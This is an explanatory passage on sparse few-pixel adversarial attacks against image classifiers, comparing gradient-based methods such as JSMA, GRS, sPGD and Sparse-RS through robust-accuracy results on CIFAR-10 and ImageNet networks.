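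Most of the derivatives in these maps are close to zero, but few are exactly zero. The adversarial distance of Papernot and colleagues counts features with a score above zero, so it would stay the same if most scores shrank without changing sign, even if only a handful of features still had much effect.

A sparse map also isn't necessarily a better guide for an attacker. Both papers tested robust ImageNet ResNet-50 networks from the same research group. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the predicted effects had far more extreme outliers on the robust network than on an ordinary ResNet-50, with a kurtosis (a measure of outliers) of 303 compared with 55. But the robust network's predicted and true rankings had a correlation of only 0.06, so the few pixels its map singles out are often the wrong ones to change.

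### More reliable uses of the derivative

The sign of a derivative is a better guide than its size. A pixel in a colour image has eight extreme values, because each of its three channels can be at its minimum or maximum. The signs of the three derivatives select one of these values. The selected value was the best of the eight in 26 to 36 per cent of cases on the nine RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, and in 15 to 23 per cent on ImageNet. A random guess would be right in 12.5 per cent of cases. Choosing a value requires only three correct signs, whereas choosing a pixel requires comparing thousands of predictions, each with its own error.

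Derivatives can also help an attacker decide which changes to undo. The researchers estimated how much each changed pixel contributed by multiplying its derivative by the size of its change. On the four robust ImageNet networks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effect of restoring the pixel. The correlation for adding a pixel to those already changed was at most 0.12 on the same networks. The advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the estimate worked well on some robust networks and poorly on others, with a negative correlation on sAT and sTRADES.

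For example, once pixels M and N are both full, M's slope is almost zero and N's is still 0.9, so the estimate correctly identifies M as the one to restore. JSMA can't use this information because it never restores a pixel. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack does use it, which may be one reason it needs fewer changes than JSMA.

### Letting the loss decide

The paper's remedy is to use the derivative to suggest a change and then run the network to decide whether to keep it. Its attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), starts with k random pixels changed. At each step it does the following:

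1. Choose some unchanged pixels to add and the same number of changed pixels to restore, favouring those that the gradient ranks highly.
2. Set the added pixels to the extreme values given by the signs of their derivatives.
3. Run the network on the new image and keep the swap only if the margin falls.

The first step chooses pixels at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where z is a pixel's score in standard deviations above the average and T, the temperature, controls how closely the search follows the ranking. GRS uses a temperature of 4 for adding pixels and 1 for restoring them, because the second ranking is usually more reliable. A pixel three standard deviations above average is about twice as likely to be chosen as an average one at a temperature of 4, and 20 times as likely at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, the search would always pick the top pixel,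 as JSMA picks the top pair. After a rejected swap, the search avoids the pixels it has just tried until it accepts another swap.

The check in the third step matters far more than the ranking. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap, the share of CIFAR-10 images that survived the attack rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. In a slightly simpler version of GRS, choosing pixels at random instead of by gradient raised that share by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. The ranking would probably matter more in a shorter search, because GRS has 10,000 steps to correct poor suggestions, while JSMA has at most 56 under the MNIST limit.

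JSMA runs the network after each change too, but only to see whether it predicts the target yet. It keeps the change even if the target has become less probable. An attacker could instead try the ten highest-scoring pairs at each step and keep the one that makes the target most probable. This would take up to 560 extra predictions in 56 steps. With M and N as candidates, the attacker would keep N. The paper doesn't test this version, so how much it would help is unknown.

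### What carries over to JSMA

The paper cites JSMA but doesn't run it, and it measures the margin of the true class rather than the product of alpha and beta. The limit on the error still applies to JSMA, because its derivation works for any output whose slope changes at a bounded rate. It applies separately to the target's output and to the sum of the others, so both factors of the product can be wrong. If a full change had only a fifth of the effects that alpha and beta each predict, the product would be 25 times too large. This error would do no harm if it were the same for every feature, but M and N show that it can vary widely.

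The correlations don't carry over directly to JSMA. It only needs to rank the features correctly, and predictions can be far off in size without changing the ranking. Suppose a two-class network gives the target a probability of 0.01, and filling a pixel would steadily raise the target's logit by 5 relative to the other class's. The slope of the probability predicts a gain of 0.05, while the true gain is 0.59. But if every pixel affects the logits linearly, the one with the largest slope is still the best choice.

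The measurements also come from a late stage of the search, on images that had already survived hundreds of steps. JSMA starts from the unaltered image, where derivatives may be more informative. The paper has some evidence for this. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-based suggestions lowered the margin 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000. On the ordinary network, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.0. JSMA also succeeded on 85 per cent of attempts against Combey and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network, which would be hard to explain if derivatives were useless from the start.

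Measurements of single changes also don't fully predict how well a search will do. On sTRADES, the gradient's rankings were worse than random, yet GRS fooled the model on more images than a search without the gradient did. The researchers couldn't explain this.

### How researchers test robustness to few-pixel changes now

Current tests limit how many pixels an attacker may change and report robust accuracy, the percentage of all test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. They usually let the attacker aim for any wrong class. They count changed pixels, whereas JSMA counts each colour value as a separate feature.

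*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) reported that its random swaps outperformed all the gradient-based few-pixel attacks tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper's earlier version (2020) also describes a simplified relative of JSMA for binary features that an attacker can add but not remove. This attack repeatedly adds the feature with the largest loss gradient, but the paper calls it "not particularly effective" when the attacker can only estimate the gradient.

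*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) improved on earlier gradient-based attacks with sPGD, which gives every pixel a continuous score and changes only the pixels with the highest scores. Gradient steps update the scores, so pixels can enter or leave the selected set. If the set stays the same for three steps without success, the attack restarts with random scores. One version updates the values of only the selected pixels, while another explores more widely by updating the values of all pixels.

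Zhong and Liu combined the two versions with Sparse-RS in a test called sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds. They tested two networks trained with an older attack, PGD0, which takes a gradient step on all pixels and then keeps only the largest changes. With a limit of 20 pixels, the networks' robust accuracies were 56.0 and 61.1 per cent under PGD0, but 2.4 and 4.5 per cent under sAA. A weak attack had made the networks look robust, as had happened with JSMA and defensive distillation.

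A different approach minimises the number of changed features. Gradient steps can't do this directly, because a small further change to an already changed feature doesn't alter the count. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation, the sum of d²/(d² + σ) over all features, where d is the change to a feature and σ is a small positive number. If σ is 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09.

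*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared these attacks in 2026, with 10,000 steps each. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for six of its networks, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The sPGD column shows the result of the stronger of the two versions for each network.

| Network | Pixel limit | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS | σ-zero | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
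| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.8 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 58.6 |

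No single attack in sAA is the strongest on every network, which is why sAA combines them. GRS came within one percentage point of sAA or beat it in 17 of the 18 main comparisons, using less than half of sAA's maximum computation. GRS was clearly weaker than sAA on the CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to σ-zero, because σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values and the test counts changed pixels, but σ-zero was still about as strong as GRS on two of the five ImageNet networks.

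The table also shows that training against small changes to every pixel gives little protection against large changes to a few. Changing 20 of the 1,024 pixels was enough to make the two networks trained this way misclassify nearly all the images. Only sTRADES, which was trained on few-pixel attacks, classified most of them correctly.

GreedyPixel is the attack in the table most similar to JSMA, and it is far weaker than the others on every network except sTRADES. JSMA should do better than GreedyPixel because it doesn't fix its ranking at the start.

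Two separate experiments on CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison with JSMA. Both limited the attack to 8 pixels and used ordinary networks with similar ResNet-18 designs. The non-targeted JSMA of Gao and colleagues succeeded on 43.79 per cent of the images. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, sAA left only 0.6 per cent of the images correctly classified. The networks and settings differ, but such a large gap suggests that testing with JSMA would greatly overstate a network's robustness. JSMA is much faster, taking about 12 milliseconds per image compared with roughly 140 for GRS and over 500 for sAA, though on different hardware.

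Researchers also disagree about what a sparse attack should minimise. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that can minimise the number of changed colour values, pixels or groups of neighbouring pixels. The paper reports a success rate of 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but this isn't comparable with the robust accuracies above because the attack has no fixed limit on the number of changes.

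Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, object to counting changed pixels because a count treats an invisible change the same as a large one. They used measures that mostly ignore tiny changes, and varied p, which sets how the norm limiting the attack weighs large changes against small ones. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5, between L1 and L2, gave the best balance between sparse and smooth changes.

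Sparse attacks are also useful for testing detectors, which are meant to recognise altered inputs rather than classify them correctly. *USAD* (2026) tested its statistical detector on sPGD attacks limited to changing 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels, and reported a detection rate of 1.000 in nearly every setting. Large changes to isolated pixels can fool a classifier and still be easy to detect, as with JSMA's altered digits.
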